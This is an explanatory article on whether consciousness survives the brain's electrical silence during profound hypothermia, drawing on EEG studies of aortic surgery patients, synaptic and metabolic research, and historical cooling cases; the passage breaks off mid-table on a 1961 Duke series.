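# Whether consciousness survives a temporary shutdown of the brain: evidence from profound hypothermia

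## What it means for a brain to shut down and for consciousness to survive

In profound hypothermia, the body's deep organs are colder than about 20 °C. The heart usually stops, and the brain's electrical activity can fade until electrodes on the scalp detect none. Surgeons cool patients this far when they have to interrupt the brain's blood supply. People have also reached this state by accident, in snow or icy water, and experimenters have induced it in dogs, monkeys and other animals. Many died, but others woke after rewarming and seemed to have kept their memories and character. Philosophers have long asked whether a mind has to run without a break to remain the same mind, and these recoveries let them consider real cases instead of the mostly imagined ones they had relied on.

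### One patient and three questions

The BBC's *Surgeons use cold to suspend life* reported in 2010 on Esmail Dezhbod, who was 59 when the Yale heart surgeon John Elefteriades operated on his aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery from the heart that could have burst and killed him. Because of where the aneurysm lay, Elefteriades could not repair it without cutting off blood to the brain. In this procedure, he cools the patient to 18 °C, stops the circulation, makes the repair, then warms the patient and restarts the heart with an electric shock. Before the operation, Dezhbod said he had hugged his children that morning and told them all would be well, but had kept the danger from them. Afterwards he was in pain, but he said, "I know that my problem has been solved."

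A good deal follows from that short remark. Dezhbod was awake, he could speak, and he remembered that he had had a problem. Whether his brain had been electrically silent is a little less certain. Elefteriades speaks of "no signs of brain activity", but he was describing the technique in general, and 18 °C does not silence every brain. According to WFSA's *Cardiothoracic Anaesthesia*, a teaching text from the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists, about 60% of patients have a flat EEG at that temperature. (The EEG, or electroencephalogram, is a recording of the brain's electrical activity made through electrodes on the head.)

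*Neuropsychological consequences of circulatory arrest with hypothermia* (Pugsley, Treasure and colleagues, 1989) includes an EEG recording. The patient, also an aortic case, had no EEG activity for a prolonged period while cooled and given a barbiturate, a sedative that can flatten the EEG by itself. Later tests found the patient's mental functions remarkably well preserved, except for memory for words after a delay and performance on the Trail Making Test, a timed test of joining scattered numbers and letters in order. The cold may not have caused those losses. A study summarised in CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* compared 29 aortic patients whose circulation had stopped with 33 whose circulation had not, and about as many in each group had deficits, some of them in memory.

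Three separate questions arise about patients like these:

1. Does the capacity for consciousness return?
2. Does the patient experience anything during the silence?
3. Is the one who wakes the same subject, with the same consciousness?

To ask whether consciousness survives a temporary shutdown of the brain is to ask whether it returns afterward, whether any experience continues during the shutdown, and whether the person who wakes is the same person as before. The first question is the easiest to answer, since a patient who wakes and talks has plainly regained the capacity for consciousness, but this recovery doesn't answer the other two.

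Dezhbod's waking is evidence about his brain after rewarming, but it does not show whether he experienced anything while his circulation was stopped. He would have woken and made the same remark about his problem whether he had experienced nothing or had a dim, dreamlike episode that left no trace. A brain has the capacity for consciousness when it is arranged so that it would produce experience if it were working, and it can keep that arrangement through a period in which it produces none.

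Identity is harder, because the word "same" has two meanings. Two copies of a book are the same in that they are exactly alike, but they are still two books. Numerical identity is the stricter relation of being one and the same thing. If someone had removed Dezhbod during the silence and left a perfect duplicate in the bed, the duplicate would seem to remember hugging the children, would love them as much, and would pass every test a psychologist could set. Tests of memory and character measure likeness, so they cannot by themselves establish that the person who woke up is the one who went to sleep. A poor result can mislead too, since the patient of Pugsley and colleagues did badly on delayed recall, and no one would conclude that a different person had woken up.

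In the actual cases, the body and the brain are there throughout, and only their activity stops. Whether that matters depends on what a subject is, and theories of personal identity disagree about that. Another worry is whether the consciousness that returns is "the same consciousness". A stream of consciousness is a series of experiences in which the subject feels each one flow into the next. Perhaps the same person wakes, but one stream ended on the operating table and another began in intensive care. If some experience continued throughout the brain's silence, the stream might have no gap, and much of the puzzle would go away.

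### Consciousness without responses or memories

A subject is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that subject, a formula the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. There is something it is like to have a toothache or to hear a door slam, but presumably nothing it is like to be a door. The definition is deliberately minimal, so a subject can be conscious without language, self-reflection or the ability to tell anybody about the experience.

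Doctors cannot observe consciousness in this sense, so they check whether the patient responds, for example by opening the eyes, squeezing a hand or answering a question. This works well enough in daily life, although a sleeper can be dreaming without responding. It fails completely in surgery, where patients may be given drugs that paralyse them. Mauduit, Anselmi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest for Aortic Surgery Trigger Near-Death Experience?*, report that their patients received drugs including propofol, which causes unconsciousness, and cisatracurium, which paralyses the muscles. A patient given only cisatracurium would be awake but unable to move, so stillness on the operating table is almost worthless as evidence about consciousness at any temperature.

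Memory is only a somewhat better guide. Mauduit and colleagues interviewed 67 patients whose circulation had stopped for an average of 27 minutes, at a mean body temperature of 23.7 °C. None remembered anything from the period of unconsciousness, but they may have had experiences and forgotten them. The general anaesthesia lasted almost 16 hours on average, so a memory from those 27 minutes would have had to survive many more hours of drugs, which Mauduit and colleagues acknowledge may have erased memories. They also did not record the EEG, and many of the brains were probably still active at that temperature.

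A person can also retain a memory without knowing it. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) played the names of three fruits through headphones to patients while their blood flow was stopped for surgery. Some days later they tested explicit recall by asking whether the patients remembered hearing any words, then tested implicit learning by asking for the first three fruits that came to mind. None of the 35 patients they interviewed recalled the words, but three named the right fruits. This is thin evidence of learning, because the fruits were apple, pear and banana, which many people would name unprompted. Even a convincing result would not by itself show that the patients were conscious, because a brain might register a sound without any conscious experience of it.

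### Four things that can stop

A brain consists largely of neurons and the cells that support them. A neuron holds a small voltage across its outer membrane and can discharge it in a brief pulse. Neurons meet at junctions called synapses, where the pulse releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and most neuroscientists think lasting memories depend largely on these changes.

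When people say a cold brain has "shut down", they may be referring to behaviour, electrical activity, metabolism or physical structure.

Behaviour stops first. In surgery, this happens when the anaesthetist gives the drugs, while the patient is still warm and the brain is still electrically active.

An EEG measures the summed voltage of many neurons acting in step, mostly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Quantitative Electroencephalography Monitoring in Type A Aortic Dissection Surgery* (Wang, Qu and Wang, 2024) gives figures for a processed form of the recording, in which a normal trace has an upper edge between 10 and 50 microvolts (millionths of a volt) and a lower edge between 5 and 10. In burst suppression, strong bursts alternate with stretches of little or no activity. In electrocerebral silence, also called a flat or isoelectric EEG, even the upper edge is below 5 microvolts.

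"Silence" here means that the electrodes detect almost no activity, though some may remain. Wang and colleagues used only four leads and warn that so few may miss activity in other parts of the brain. Neurons deep below the cortex, or neurons firing out of step with each other, could also be active while the trace is flat.

The prognosis after a flat EEG also depends on temperature. In general, Wang and colleagues treat electrocerebral silence as a sign of severe damage to the cortex or of brain death, with a very poor prognosis. But during surgery, they saw the EEG go flat as the patient cooled and return to baseline as the patient warmed.

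Metabolism, the chemistry by which cells use oxygen and fuel to maintain themselves, slows in the cold but does not stop. The *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system* reports that oxygen consumption halves with every 10 °C of cooling. Cooling from 37 °C to 18 °C therefore halves it nearly twice, leaving the brain using a little over a quarter of the oxygen it uses when warm. The WFSA text gives a fall of 7% per degree, which comes to about the same. Once blood flow stops, no fresh oxygen arrives, so the cells have to use whatever they have left.

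Physical structure, finally, means the cells, their membranes and the pattern of their connections. It lasts or decays rather than stopping, so a brain that produces no experience can still have the structure it needs to produce some. A cooled patient's brain keeps this structure, while a corpse's decays. *Surgery on ice* (Costandi, 2012) calls such a patient "technically dead", which is fair as far as heartbeat and breathing go.

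Distinguishing the four also limits what we can conclude from a recovery. If a patient wakes after a flat EEG, the capacity for consciousness did not depend on continuous electrical activity of the kind an EEG can detect. This does not show that the capacity would survive a complete halt of metabolism, because metabolism never stopped completely in these patients.

### Why the cold matters

Circulatory arrest is the stopping of blood flow, either by accident or by a surgeon. At normal body temperature, it silences the brain quickly. Mauduit and colleagues cite animal experiments in which the EEG went flat within 10 to 20 seconds of the heart stopping. Brain damage begins after about four minutes, according to Costandi. So even a warm brain can be silent for a few minutes without being damaged, but a patient revived later than that may have a brain injury.

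Cold extends those few minutes. According to Costandi, most patients cooled below 20 °C survive 30 minutes without blood flow unharmed. *The History of Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Thoracic Aortic Surgery* (2018) cites findings that neurological problems become more common after 40 minutes and death after 60. A fourfold slowing of metabolism would not be enough to extend four minutes to thirty, and part of the difference may come from cold's damping of inflammation and other harmful reactions. Sleep is not comparable, because the brain stays electrically active all night. Heavy doses of barbiturates can flatten the EEG in a warm patient, but blood keeps flowing. Only cold lets doctors stop both detectable electrical activity and circulation for half an hour and then, usually, revive the patient.

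Surgeons call the operation deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* uses a common scale that divides hypothermia into mild (34 to 28 °C), moderate (28 to 20 °C), deep (20 to 14 °C) and profound (below 14 °C). Dezhbod's 18 °C would be deep on this scale. Many authors draw the lines elsewhere, and in the broader usage adopted at the start anything below about 20 °C is profound, so the temperature is more informative than the label. But doctors estimate core temperature with a probe in the oesophagus, bladder or rectum, and the brain may be warmer or colder than any of these, especially when the surgical team has packed the head in ice.

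Early methods of rewarming patients were crude. In 1952 the surgeon John Lewis cooled a five-year-old girl to 28 °C in refrigerated blankets, closed a hole in her heart, and then put her in water at 45 °C until her rectal temperature reached 36 °C. This could work because her beating heart carried the warmth inward. For a patient whose heart has stopped, doctors use extracorporeal rewarming, in which a machine outside the body draws off the blood, warms it, adds oxygen and pumps it back. The machine keeps blood circulating until the heart can take over, so warmth and oxygen reach the brain together. In the late 1950s, Will Sealy and colleagues combined a heat exchanger with an oxygenator for heart surgery, which let them cool and rewarm patients quickly through the blood.

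## What cold does to the working brain

With a heat exchanger in the circuit, a surgical team can choose how fast the patient cools. *Induced Hypothermia to 4.2°C with Neurologically Intact Survival*, by Zafren, Paal and colleagues, describes a heat exchanger at Duke University that could lower the temperature in the oesophagus by 1 °C a minute, fast enough to take a patient from 37 °C to 18 °C in about twenty minutes. As the patient cools, the EEG changes in a fairly regular order.

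### From periodic discharges to silence

Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) recorded the order in which the EEG changes during cooling in 109 patients whose surgeons were about to stop the circulation. They measured temperature in the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. As a patient cools, the EEG waves get slower and smaller. Then sharp waves recur at intervals on top of the continuing activity, a pattern neurologists call periodic discharges. With further cooling, the continuous activity breaks up into burst suppression, and finally the bursts stop too.

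| Change in the EEG | Mean temperature | Range across patients |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic discharges appear | 29.6 °C | 21.5 to 34.2 °C |
| Burst suppression appears | 24.4 °C | 15.7 to 33.0 °C |
| Electrocerebral silence | 17.8 °C | 12.5 to 27.2 °C |

Patients' EEGs changed at widely different temperatures. At 20 °C, one patient's EEG might have been flat for several degrees while another's had not yet broken into bursts. Stecker and colleagues found nothing about the patients or the surgery that significantly affected these temperatures. The EEG did take longer to go flat when cooling was slow, haemoglobin concentration was high or carbon dioxide in the blood was low. Only a temperature below 12.5 °C, or more than 50 minutes of cooling, guaranteed a flat EEG.

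A temperature that reliably silences the EEG in one study may not do so in another. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which silence came at oesophageal temperatures from 23.1 °C down to 7.2 °C, with a mean of 13.6 °C. An oesophageal probe lies close to the heart, so it will read lower than the brain's temperature if cold blood from the bypass machine chills the chest faster than the head. Research teams may also define silence differently. McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, found that studies often required activity below 2 microvolts for two to three minutes, which is stricter than the 5-microvolt limit that Wang and colleagues used.

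In 1961 the Duke team published a series of 50 patients, some of whom recovered. According to Zafren and colleagues' account of the findings, the EEG changed little until the oesophageal temperature reached the low 20s °C, then went flat between 20 and 14 °C. Stecker and colleagues found EEG silence at similar temperatures but saw the earlier stages begin near 30 °C. The Duke team may not have counted periodic discharges as much of a change, or their probes and anaesthetics may account for the difference.

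Anaesthetics complicate all of these figures because they also suppress the EEG. In one comparison that Bao and colleagues cite, the barbiturate thiopental alone suppressed the EEG for 1.3 minutes and hypothermia alone for 4.8 minutes, but the two together suppressed it for 26 to 29 minutes. So cold and drugs often combine to produce a flat trace in the operating theatre, and a patient given less anaesthetic might need to be colder to reach it. Cold still has a considerable effect by itself, since the Duke team needed only minimal concentrations of anaesthetic below 32 °C.

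Burst suppression deepens gradually as the brain cools. *Etiology of Burst Suppression EEG Patterns* describes an analysis of eleven surgical patients in whom the bursts grew exponentially shorter and the gaps between them exponentially longer during cooling. One explanation, which Bao and colleagues summarise, involves ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Cold, anaesthetics and lack of oxygen all slow a neuron's production of ATP, and during a burst the neuron uses ATP faster than it can replace it. When the level drops, certain potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the cell's voltage moves away from the point at which it fires. The cell then rests until ATP builds up again and the channels close, which allows another burst. When ATP production is slower, each recovery takes longer, so the gaps lengthen. An advantage of this model is that it could explain the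 effects of both cold and drugs with one mechanism.

Rewarming brings the stages back in reverse order. However, in recordings that Bao and colleagues cite, the EEG slowed linearly with temperature during cooling, while its relation to temperature during rewarming was nonlinear.

### Why synapses fail before nerve fibres

A pulse travels along a nerve fibre because the change of voltage in one patch of membrane opens channels in the next. Sodium flows in and potassium flows out, both down gradients the cell has already built up. Crossing a synapse takes many more steps. Calcium enters the nerve terminal and makes small packets of transmitter, called vesicles, fuse with the membrane. The transmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors, which let ions into the next cell. The terminal then has to refill its vesicles, which takes energy and a series of chemical reactions. Cold slows all of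 this, and a shortfall at any step weakens the signal.

Volgushev, Vidyasagar and colleagues (2000), in *Synaptic Transmission in the Neocortex during Reversible Cooling*, measured the effects of cooling on slices of rat visual cortex. They kept the slices alive in oxygenated fluid and recorded from inside 32 neurons, varying the temperature between 35 and 7 °C while they stimulated the neighbouring tissue. In one cell, the delay before a synaptic response grew from 3.4 milliseconds at 29 °C to 8.5 at 20 °C. Below 20 °C, the delays also became erratic. The size of the response held up well until about 20 °C, rising in some cells and falling in others, but below that it shrank in every cell. Neurons could still fire at much lower temperatures. Some produced pulses at 9 or 10 °C if the stimulus was strong enough, and firing stopped completely only well below 10 °C.

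As the cells cooled from normal temperature, they became easier to excite before they failed. Volgushev and colleagues gave ten neurons a stimulus slightly too weak to make them fire at about 30 °C. When they cooled the slice, seven of the ten fired in response to the same stimulus, typically between 18 and 24 °C, then stopped again at lower temperatures. This happens because cold reduces the flow of potassium through the membrane far more than the flow of sodium. Potassium leaking out keeps a resting neuron's voltage well away from its firing point, so as the leak shrinks, the voltage drifts closer to that point, by about 1.3 millivolts per degree of cooling. At first this compensates for weaker synapses, but in deeper cold the voltage drifts so far that the cell can no longer fire.

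Cultured or sliced tissue from another part of the brain behaves similarly. In *The Influence of Cold Temperature on Cellular Excitability of Hippocampal Networks*, all 25 neurons fired vigorously when cooled, but 20 stopped when the experimenters blocked the synapses with drugs. Most of the cells were therefore firing because cold had made the network around them more active. Surgical patients may show a similar effect. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which steady hypothermia made the cortex's response to nerve stimulation 26% larger, though it also came later. Periodic discharges could be another sign of this excitability, but that is only a guess, because they appear at around 30 °C, several degrees above the range in which the rat cells were most excitable.

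The human evidence that synapses fail first comes from those same nerve tests. Stecker and colleagues stimulated a nerve and recorded the response at different levels of the nervous system. The response of the cortex disappeared at a mean of 21.4 °C, whereas a response that arises around the upper spinal cord lasted until 17.3 °C. We would expect this if synapses fail first, because the signal has to cross more of them to reach the cortex. The evidence is not conclusive, because the cortex and the spinal cord may not have been equally cold.

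An EEG records mostly the summed voltages from synapses. At 18 °C, synapses are weak and their timing is erratic, so the EEG can go silent even if individual neurons can still fire. Rat neurons in a dish still fired at roughly 9 °C. If human neurons are similar, this suggests that when electrocerebral silence begins, neurons have lost communication with one another but can still fire.

### How much metabolism is left

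According to WFSA, signalling accounts for 40% of the brain's oxygen consumption, and keeping the cells intact accounts for the other 60%. A drug that only stopped neurons from signalling could save at most the 40%. Cold protects the brain better because it also slows the upkeep of the cells.

To express the slowing as a number, physiologists use the Q10, the factor by which a rate changes when the temperature changes by 10 °C:

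rate at T = rate at 37 °C × Q10^((T − 37)/10)

In *Cerebral metabolic suppression during hypothermic circulatory arrest in humans* (1999), McCullough, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the brain's oxygen consumption fell in 37 adults during cooling for surgery. They used an ultrasonic probe to measure blood flow in the left carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and compared the oxygen in arterial blood with the oxygen in blood leaving the head through the jugular vein. They multiplied blood flow by the oxygen removed to get the rate of consumption. The Q10 was 2.3, meaning that consumption fell by a factor of 2.3 for every 10°C of cooling.

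At 15 °C the exponent is (15 − 37)/10, or −2.2, and 2.3 to the power of −2.2 is 0.16, so about 16% of normal metabolism remains. McCullough and colleagues assumed that the brain can safely go without blood for 5 minutes at 37 °C and that cold protects it only by slowing metabolism. The safe time at 15 °C would then be 5 minutes divided by 0.16, or about 31 minutes. Their own figures are 17% of normal metabolism and 29 minutes. The table uses a Q10 of exactly 2.3 throughout.

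| Brain temperature | Metabolism remaining | Predicted safe time without blood flow |
|---|---|---|
| 37 °C | 100% | 5 minutes |
| 28 °C | 47% | 11 minutes |
| 20 °C | 24% | 21 minutes |
| 18 °C | 21% | 24 minutes |
| 15 °C | 16% | 31 minutes |
| 11.8 °C | 12% | 41 minutes |
| 7 °C | 8% | 61 minutes |

These times depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Using Costandi's four minutes for a warm brain, instead of five, reduces the allowance at 15 °C from 31 minutes to 25. Keeping the five minutes but using a Q10 of 2, which means that metabolism halves for every 10 °C of cooling, reduces it to 23. The calculation also treats the Q10 as constant at all temperatures, but WFSA says that metabolism falls faster below 20 °C. If so, the real allowance at low temperatures would be longer. The calculation also assumes that the whole brain is at the stated temperature and that the cold itself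 does no harm.

The table also makes a more basic assumption, that injury depends only on how much oxygen the brain has gone without. Cold dampens inflammation too, so the true limits could be longer than the table predicts. On the other hand, there is no sharp line between safe and unsafe durations. *Cerebral metabolism and circulatory arrest* found that in animals at 18 °C, the impairment of brain metabolism after an arrest rose in direct proportion to the arrest's length, with no threshold below which there was no impairment.

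Still, the formula's predictions are close to the estimates in *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, which gives safe times of 20 to 30 minutes between 14.1 and 20 °C, and 10 to 20 minutes between 20.1 and 28 °C. This agreement would be stronger confirmation if the estimates came from patients' outcomes alone, but they may rest partly on the same kind of calculation. McCullough and colleagues took their result as a warning that surgeons might need shorter arrests and lower temperatures than they were then using.

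Cooling continues to lower the brain's metabolism after the EEG goes flat. By the formula, a brain whose EEG goes flat at 18 °C still runs at about a fifth of its normal metabolic rate, and cooling it to 7 °C would cut that rate by more than half. Yet in 15 of the 40 studies that McDevitt and colleagues reviewed, teams used a flat EEG before the arrest as a sign that the brain had the best available protection. The Duke team hoped to bring tissue metabolism to "near zero". At 4.2 °C, the lowest temperature in their series, the formula still gives 6 to 7% of the normal rate, though that temperature is well outside the range in which anyone should trust the formula to a decimal place.

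### When the blood flow also stops

While the heart-lung machine keeps pumping, a cold brain needs little oxygen and gets enough. Once the surgeon stops the blood flow, the cells have only what is already in them: some dissolved oxygen, a small stock of ATP, phosphocreatine, which can quickly regenerate ATP, and a little sugar. They can still break down sugar without oxygen, but this yields far less ATP and produces lactic acid.

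Much of the ATP goes to pumps in the cell membrane. For each molecule of ATP, the main pump pushes three sodium ions out of the cell and brings two potassium ions in. This maintains the gradients the neuron needs to fire, even though ions constantly leak back. If the ATP runs out, the pumps stop while the leaks continue. Potassium collects outside the cells, sodium and then calcium flood in, and water follows, so the cells swell. The excess calcium activates enzymes that break down the cell's own proteins and membranes.

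Healthy cells continually clear glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, from the space around synapses using transporters powered by the sodium gradient. When the gradient collapses, the transporters can run backwards and release glutamate, which drives still more calcium into neighbouring neurons. Tipton and Montgomery (2021), in *The experience of drowning*, list the consequences of oxygen loss in order: the brain uses up its energy reserves, its energy metabolism fails, its function deteriorates, the person loses consciousness, and finally neurons suffer irreversible injury.

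In a warm brain this takes minutes. Cold delays it by reducing the brain's energy use, but doesn't slow every process equally. *Personalized approach in brain protection by hypothermia* found that the initial rate of glutamate uptake in isolated nerve terminals fell by 44% between 37 and 17 °C, from 2.63 to 1.48 nanomoles per minute per milligram of protein. A Q10 of 2.3 implies that oxygen use falls by about 81% over the same range. The comparison is rough because the uptake figure comes from a test tube and the oxygen figure from whole patients. But if it holds in a living brain, cold slows glutamate clearance much less than it reduces energy demand, and a single Q10 cannot describe both.

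Researchers mostly have to infer how far the gradients run down in a patient during half an hour at 18 °C. A patient who wakes unharmed presumably never reached widespread flooding, or reached it only briefly. Small changes in supply or temperature seem to matter a lot near the limit. In the animal experiments at 18 °C, packing the head in ice improved the recovery of metabolism after an hour's arrest by more than 50%. A blood flow of 5 to 10 millilitres per kilogram per minute, a tenth or less of the full pump flow, gave better results than no flow.

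Loss of blood flow can also flatten the EEG of a brain that is not cold enough to fall silent by itself. Keenan and colleagues (2016) monitored 71 patients whom surgeons had cooled only moderately, and all still had EEG activity when the circulation stopped. In 32 of them the activity then vanished abruptly, and in most of those it returned once the team pumped blood to the brain through one artery. The flat EEG in these patients was a sign of oxygen shortage. When a patient's EEG goes flat at 18 °C with the pump still running, the brain cells have enough oxygen, so the patient is in a much better state for surgeons to stop the circulation.

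### What could carry memory through

If a patient wakes after half an hour of flat EEG and knows their children's names, their brain must have stored those names in something more durable than continuous signalling. A thought in progress when the anaesthetic took effect may not survive, because neuroscientists think the brain holds such thoughts partly through continued firing.

The obvious candidates for what persists through the shutdown are the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of each synapse. That strength depends on how many receptors sit in the receiving membrane and on the protein scaffold that holds them in place. None of these needs a pulse every second to persist. Cells generally replace their proteins over days, so a half-hour arrest is short by comparison.

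Xie, Chen and Murphy (2012), in *Dendritic Spines and Pre-Synaptic Boutons Are Stable Despite Local Deep Hypothermic Challenge*, tested whether synapses survive cooling. They pumped cold water through a metal plate fitted to each of seven anaesthetised mice, holding the surface of the cortex at about 22 °C for four hours while the rest of the body stayed warm. They used a microscope to track dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. By the end of two hours' rewarming, 6 of 933 spines had disappeared and 2 new ones had formed. Of 630 boutons, the swellings on the sending side of the synapse, 2 had disappeared. Mice that stayed warm showed about as little change.

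The wiring stayed in place while the power of the EEG fell to half or less in the cold and then mostly recovered. This is good evidence about a brain at 22 °C with blood still flowing, but a patient in circulatory arrest is colder and has no blood flow. Xie and colleagues mention that in slices of brain tissue at 5 to 7 °C, by contrast, beads formed along the dendrites, and too many spines grew back on rewarming. Hibernating ground squirrels also lose spines in the cold and regrow them.

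Cold also changes the molecular make-up of synapses. *Temperature-dependent structural plasticity of hippocampal synapses* reports that in cultured rat neurons, three hours at 18 to 22 °C increased the amount of Homer, a scaffold protein at excitatory synapses, and gephyrin, which does a similar job at inhibitory ones. This need not erase memories. If all the synapses grow stronger together, the differences between them, which presumably carry the memory, could remain. But neither experiment tested whether an animal remembered anything, so they support the idea that memory's physical basis can survive the cold without showing that it does.

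### Activity that scalp electrodes do not detect

A flat scalp EEG doesn't rule out activity in deep or unsynchronised neurons. Activity in small groups of neurons near the surface may not register either, because the signal has to pass through fluid, skull and skin. The studies that McDevitt and colleagues reviewed used between 2 and 21 electrodes, and 17 of the 40 gave little or no information about the technical standards of the recording. Two studies that report electrocerebral silence may therefore differ in what brain activity they ruled out.

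The largest gap in the evidence concerns deep brain structures. Bao and colleagues note that the brainstem's responses to sound can still be recorded at 20 to 25 °C, when the cortex's responses to nerve stimulation have already disappeared. Technicians detect the brainstem's responses by playing many clicks and averaging the recordings, because each response is far too small to see in the ordinary trace. These recordings show that the brainstem can carry a signal at those temperatures, but not how much it was doing without a stimulus.

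*Human Brain Activity Patterns beyond the Isoelectric Line of Extreme Deep Coma* (Kroeger, Florea and Amzica, 2013) reports more striking activity in warm brains. The researchers gave 26 cats increasing doses of the anaesthetic isoflurane and recorded from the scalp, the cortex and the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory. The EEG showed burst suppression at 2% isoflurane and went flat at 3%, but the hippocampus kept up a rhythmic activity that the researchers call ripples. The ripples slowed from about 16 cycles a second during burst suppression to about 2 in the deepest anaesthesia, and grew roughly tenfold in size. Hippocampal neurons fired bursts with each ripple, while the cortical neurons took no part.

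At 4%, activity returned to the EEG. Large sharp waves appeared less than once a second, and the researchers named them ν-complexes (nu) after the Greek letter they resemble. Each began in the hippocampus and reached the cortical neurons about 43 milliseconds later. Kroeger and colleagues suggest that ripples stay local until deeper anaesthesia synchronises the hippocampal cells closely enough for a burst to pass through the next stage of the circuit and spread across the brain. So for part of the time that anaesthesia was deepening, the scalp EEG was flat while hippocampal activity was becoming more organised.

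The work began with a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose EEG showed similar waves while he was on heavy antiepileptic medication. When doctors withdrew the drugs, his EEG went flat for a time and then changed to burst suppression, as if he were passing back through the same stages. He had electrodes only on his scalp, so the hippocampal origin of his waves is an inference from the cats.

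We can't tell from these experiments whether a cold hippocampus does anything similar, because Kroeger and colleagues kept the cats at 37 °C. Isoflurane quietened the cortex but left hippocampal cells with the energy and working channels to generate their own rhythm. At 18 °C, the cells' channels would be slow and their synapses would be failing, and after blood flow stopped they would also be running short of ATP. That makes vigorous ripples less likely, but rat neurons still fired at 9 °C, so the hippocampus might not be completely quiet. To find out, someone would have to record from electrodes deep inside a cooled brain while the scalp trace was flat.

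## Patients whose brains are silenced during surgery

Surgical patients provide the best human evidence on whether the capacity for consciousness returns after the brain has been silent. The surgical team logs the patient's temperature throughout, knows to the minute how long blood flow stopped, and in some hospitals also records the EEG. But these patients are seriously ill. Many have a diseased aorta that can shed debris into the brain, and all have had major surgery under hours of anaesthesia, so if one of them wakes with a poor memory, the shutdown may not be the cause.

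### From anaesthesia to the return of the EEG

In 1975, surgeons first described using deep hypothermic circulatory arrest to protect the brain during aortic surgery (Chong, Chow and colleagues, *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Adults Undergoing Aortic Surgery*, 2004). The operation begins much like other open-heart surgery. The anaesthetist makes the patient unconscious with drugs and puts a breathing tube into the windpipe. The surgeon opens the chest and connects the large blood vessels to a heart-lung machine, whose heat exchanger starts cooling the blood.

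Cooling a patient takes an average of 12.7 minutes to produce burst suppression and 27.5 minutes (standard deviation 10 minutes) to produce electrocerebral silence, according to Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew. Their temperatures for these two stages match those of Stecker and colleagues, so the times probably come from the same 109 patients.

The team then has to decide when the brain is cold enough. Some surgeons go by temperature alone, often aiming for 18 °C, while others wait for the EEG to go flat. Among the studies that McDevitt and colleagues reviewed, one team required the EEG to stay flat for more than five minutes, and two others cooled their patients another 2 to 3 °C after it went flat. A survey cited in the review found that only about 17% of European centres routinely monitor the EEG during surgery on the aortic arch, the curved part of the aorta that supplies the brain. Many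 patients still have some brain activity at 18 °C, so the other centres may stop the pump before the brain is silent. The remaining activity presumably fades soon afterwards, for lack of oxygen.

Once the team is satisfied, it stops the pump and drains blood into the machine's reservoir. The surgeon then repairs the vessel while no blood flows through it. Many centres now keep some blood flowing to the brain during this stage. In antegrade cerebral perfusion, the machine pumps cold blood up an artery to the brain while the rest of the body gets none. In retrograde perfusion, it pumps blood backwards through a large vein.

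Surgeons who perfuse the brain often cool the patient less. *Cerebral Protection Strategies in Aortic Arch Surgery* cites a series of 544 patients, all given antegrade perfusion, in which rates of early death and major complications were similar after deep and moderate cooling. After moderate cooling, the EEG can still be active when the circulation stops, as it was in all of Keenan's patients. Some patients in studies of "hypothermic circulatory arrest" may therefore have had active brains for the whole operation.

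After the repair, the team restarts the pump and gradually warms the blood. In Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew's figures, bursts returned on average after 19 minutes of rewarming, at 21.2 °C, and continuous activity after 47 minutes, at 30.1 °C. A patient whose circulation stops for half an hour would therefore typically have a flat EEG for about 50 minutes, plus any silence before the pump stopped. Each kind of activity also returned at a higher temperature than the one at which it had disappeared. Continuous activity had given way to bursts at 24.4 °C during cooling, nearly 6 °C below the temperature at which it returned. This may be because the brain needs time to recover from the arrest, or because it warms more slowly than the probe behind the nose.

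Stecker and colleagues also found that during rewarming, the cortex's response to nerve stimulation came back before the EEG bursts did, although during cooling it is usually lost before the last bursts. So a signal from the body could reach the cortex before the cortex showed detectable activity of its own. The longer the circulation had stopped, the longer the response took to return, even in patients who had no neurological problems afterwards. The correlation was modest (r = 0.37), so the length of the arrest accounted for only about 14% of the variation in how long the response took to return.

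The risk of neurological impairment after surgery rose by a factor of 1.56 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.2) for each extra degree of warming a patient needed before the EEG became continuous. At the central estimate, a patient whose EEG became continuous at 33 °C would have nearly four times the risk of one whose EEG became continuous at 30 °C.

Stecker and colleagues found no sign that patients who were colder at the time of arrest did better. They concluded that cooling to silence gives fairly uniform protection, whatever the temperature. This does not necessarily contradict the metabolic calculations, in which each further degree of cooling lengthens the safe period of arrest. Surgeons had cooled each patient until the EEG went flat, so the coldest patients were largely those whose brains took more cooling to silence. To find out whether extra cooling helps, surgeons would have to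 cool some patients well past silence and compare them with similar patients cooled only to silence.

### Patients cooled to 9 °C and 4.2 °C

In the 1950s and early 1960s, surgeons cooled patients far below the usual 18 °C. In 1958, Niazi and Lewis, who had operated on the five-year-old girl, described a 51-year-old woman with terminal ovarian cancer. They had cooled her to 9 °C to try to treat the tumour, without operating. Zafren and colleagues recount that she recovered fully from the cooling but died of complications of the cancer 38 days later. The cooling had no evident effect on the tumour. For many years, doctors widely cited 9 °C as the lowest temperature anyone had survived with the brain intact after deliberate cooling.

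Zafren and colleagues then came across the Duke series from 1961, which had been largely forgotten. The Duke team had used cold to stop the hearts of 50 patients. Of the 47 who had heart or blood vessel surgery, 34 were 14 or younger. The other three patients were adults having brain surgery. The outcomes were mixed.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Recovered | 27 |
| Recovered at first but died within months, most likely of the original illness | 3 |
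| Woke but died within 17 days | 7 |
| Never regained consciousness and died | 5 |
| Died during the operation | 7 |
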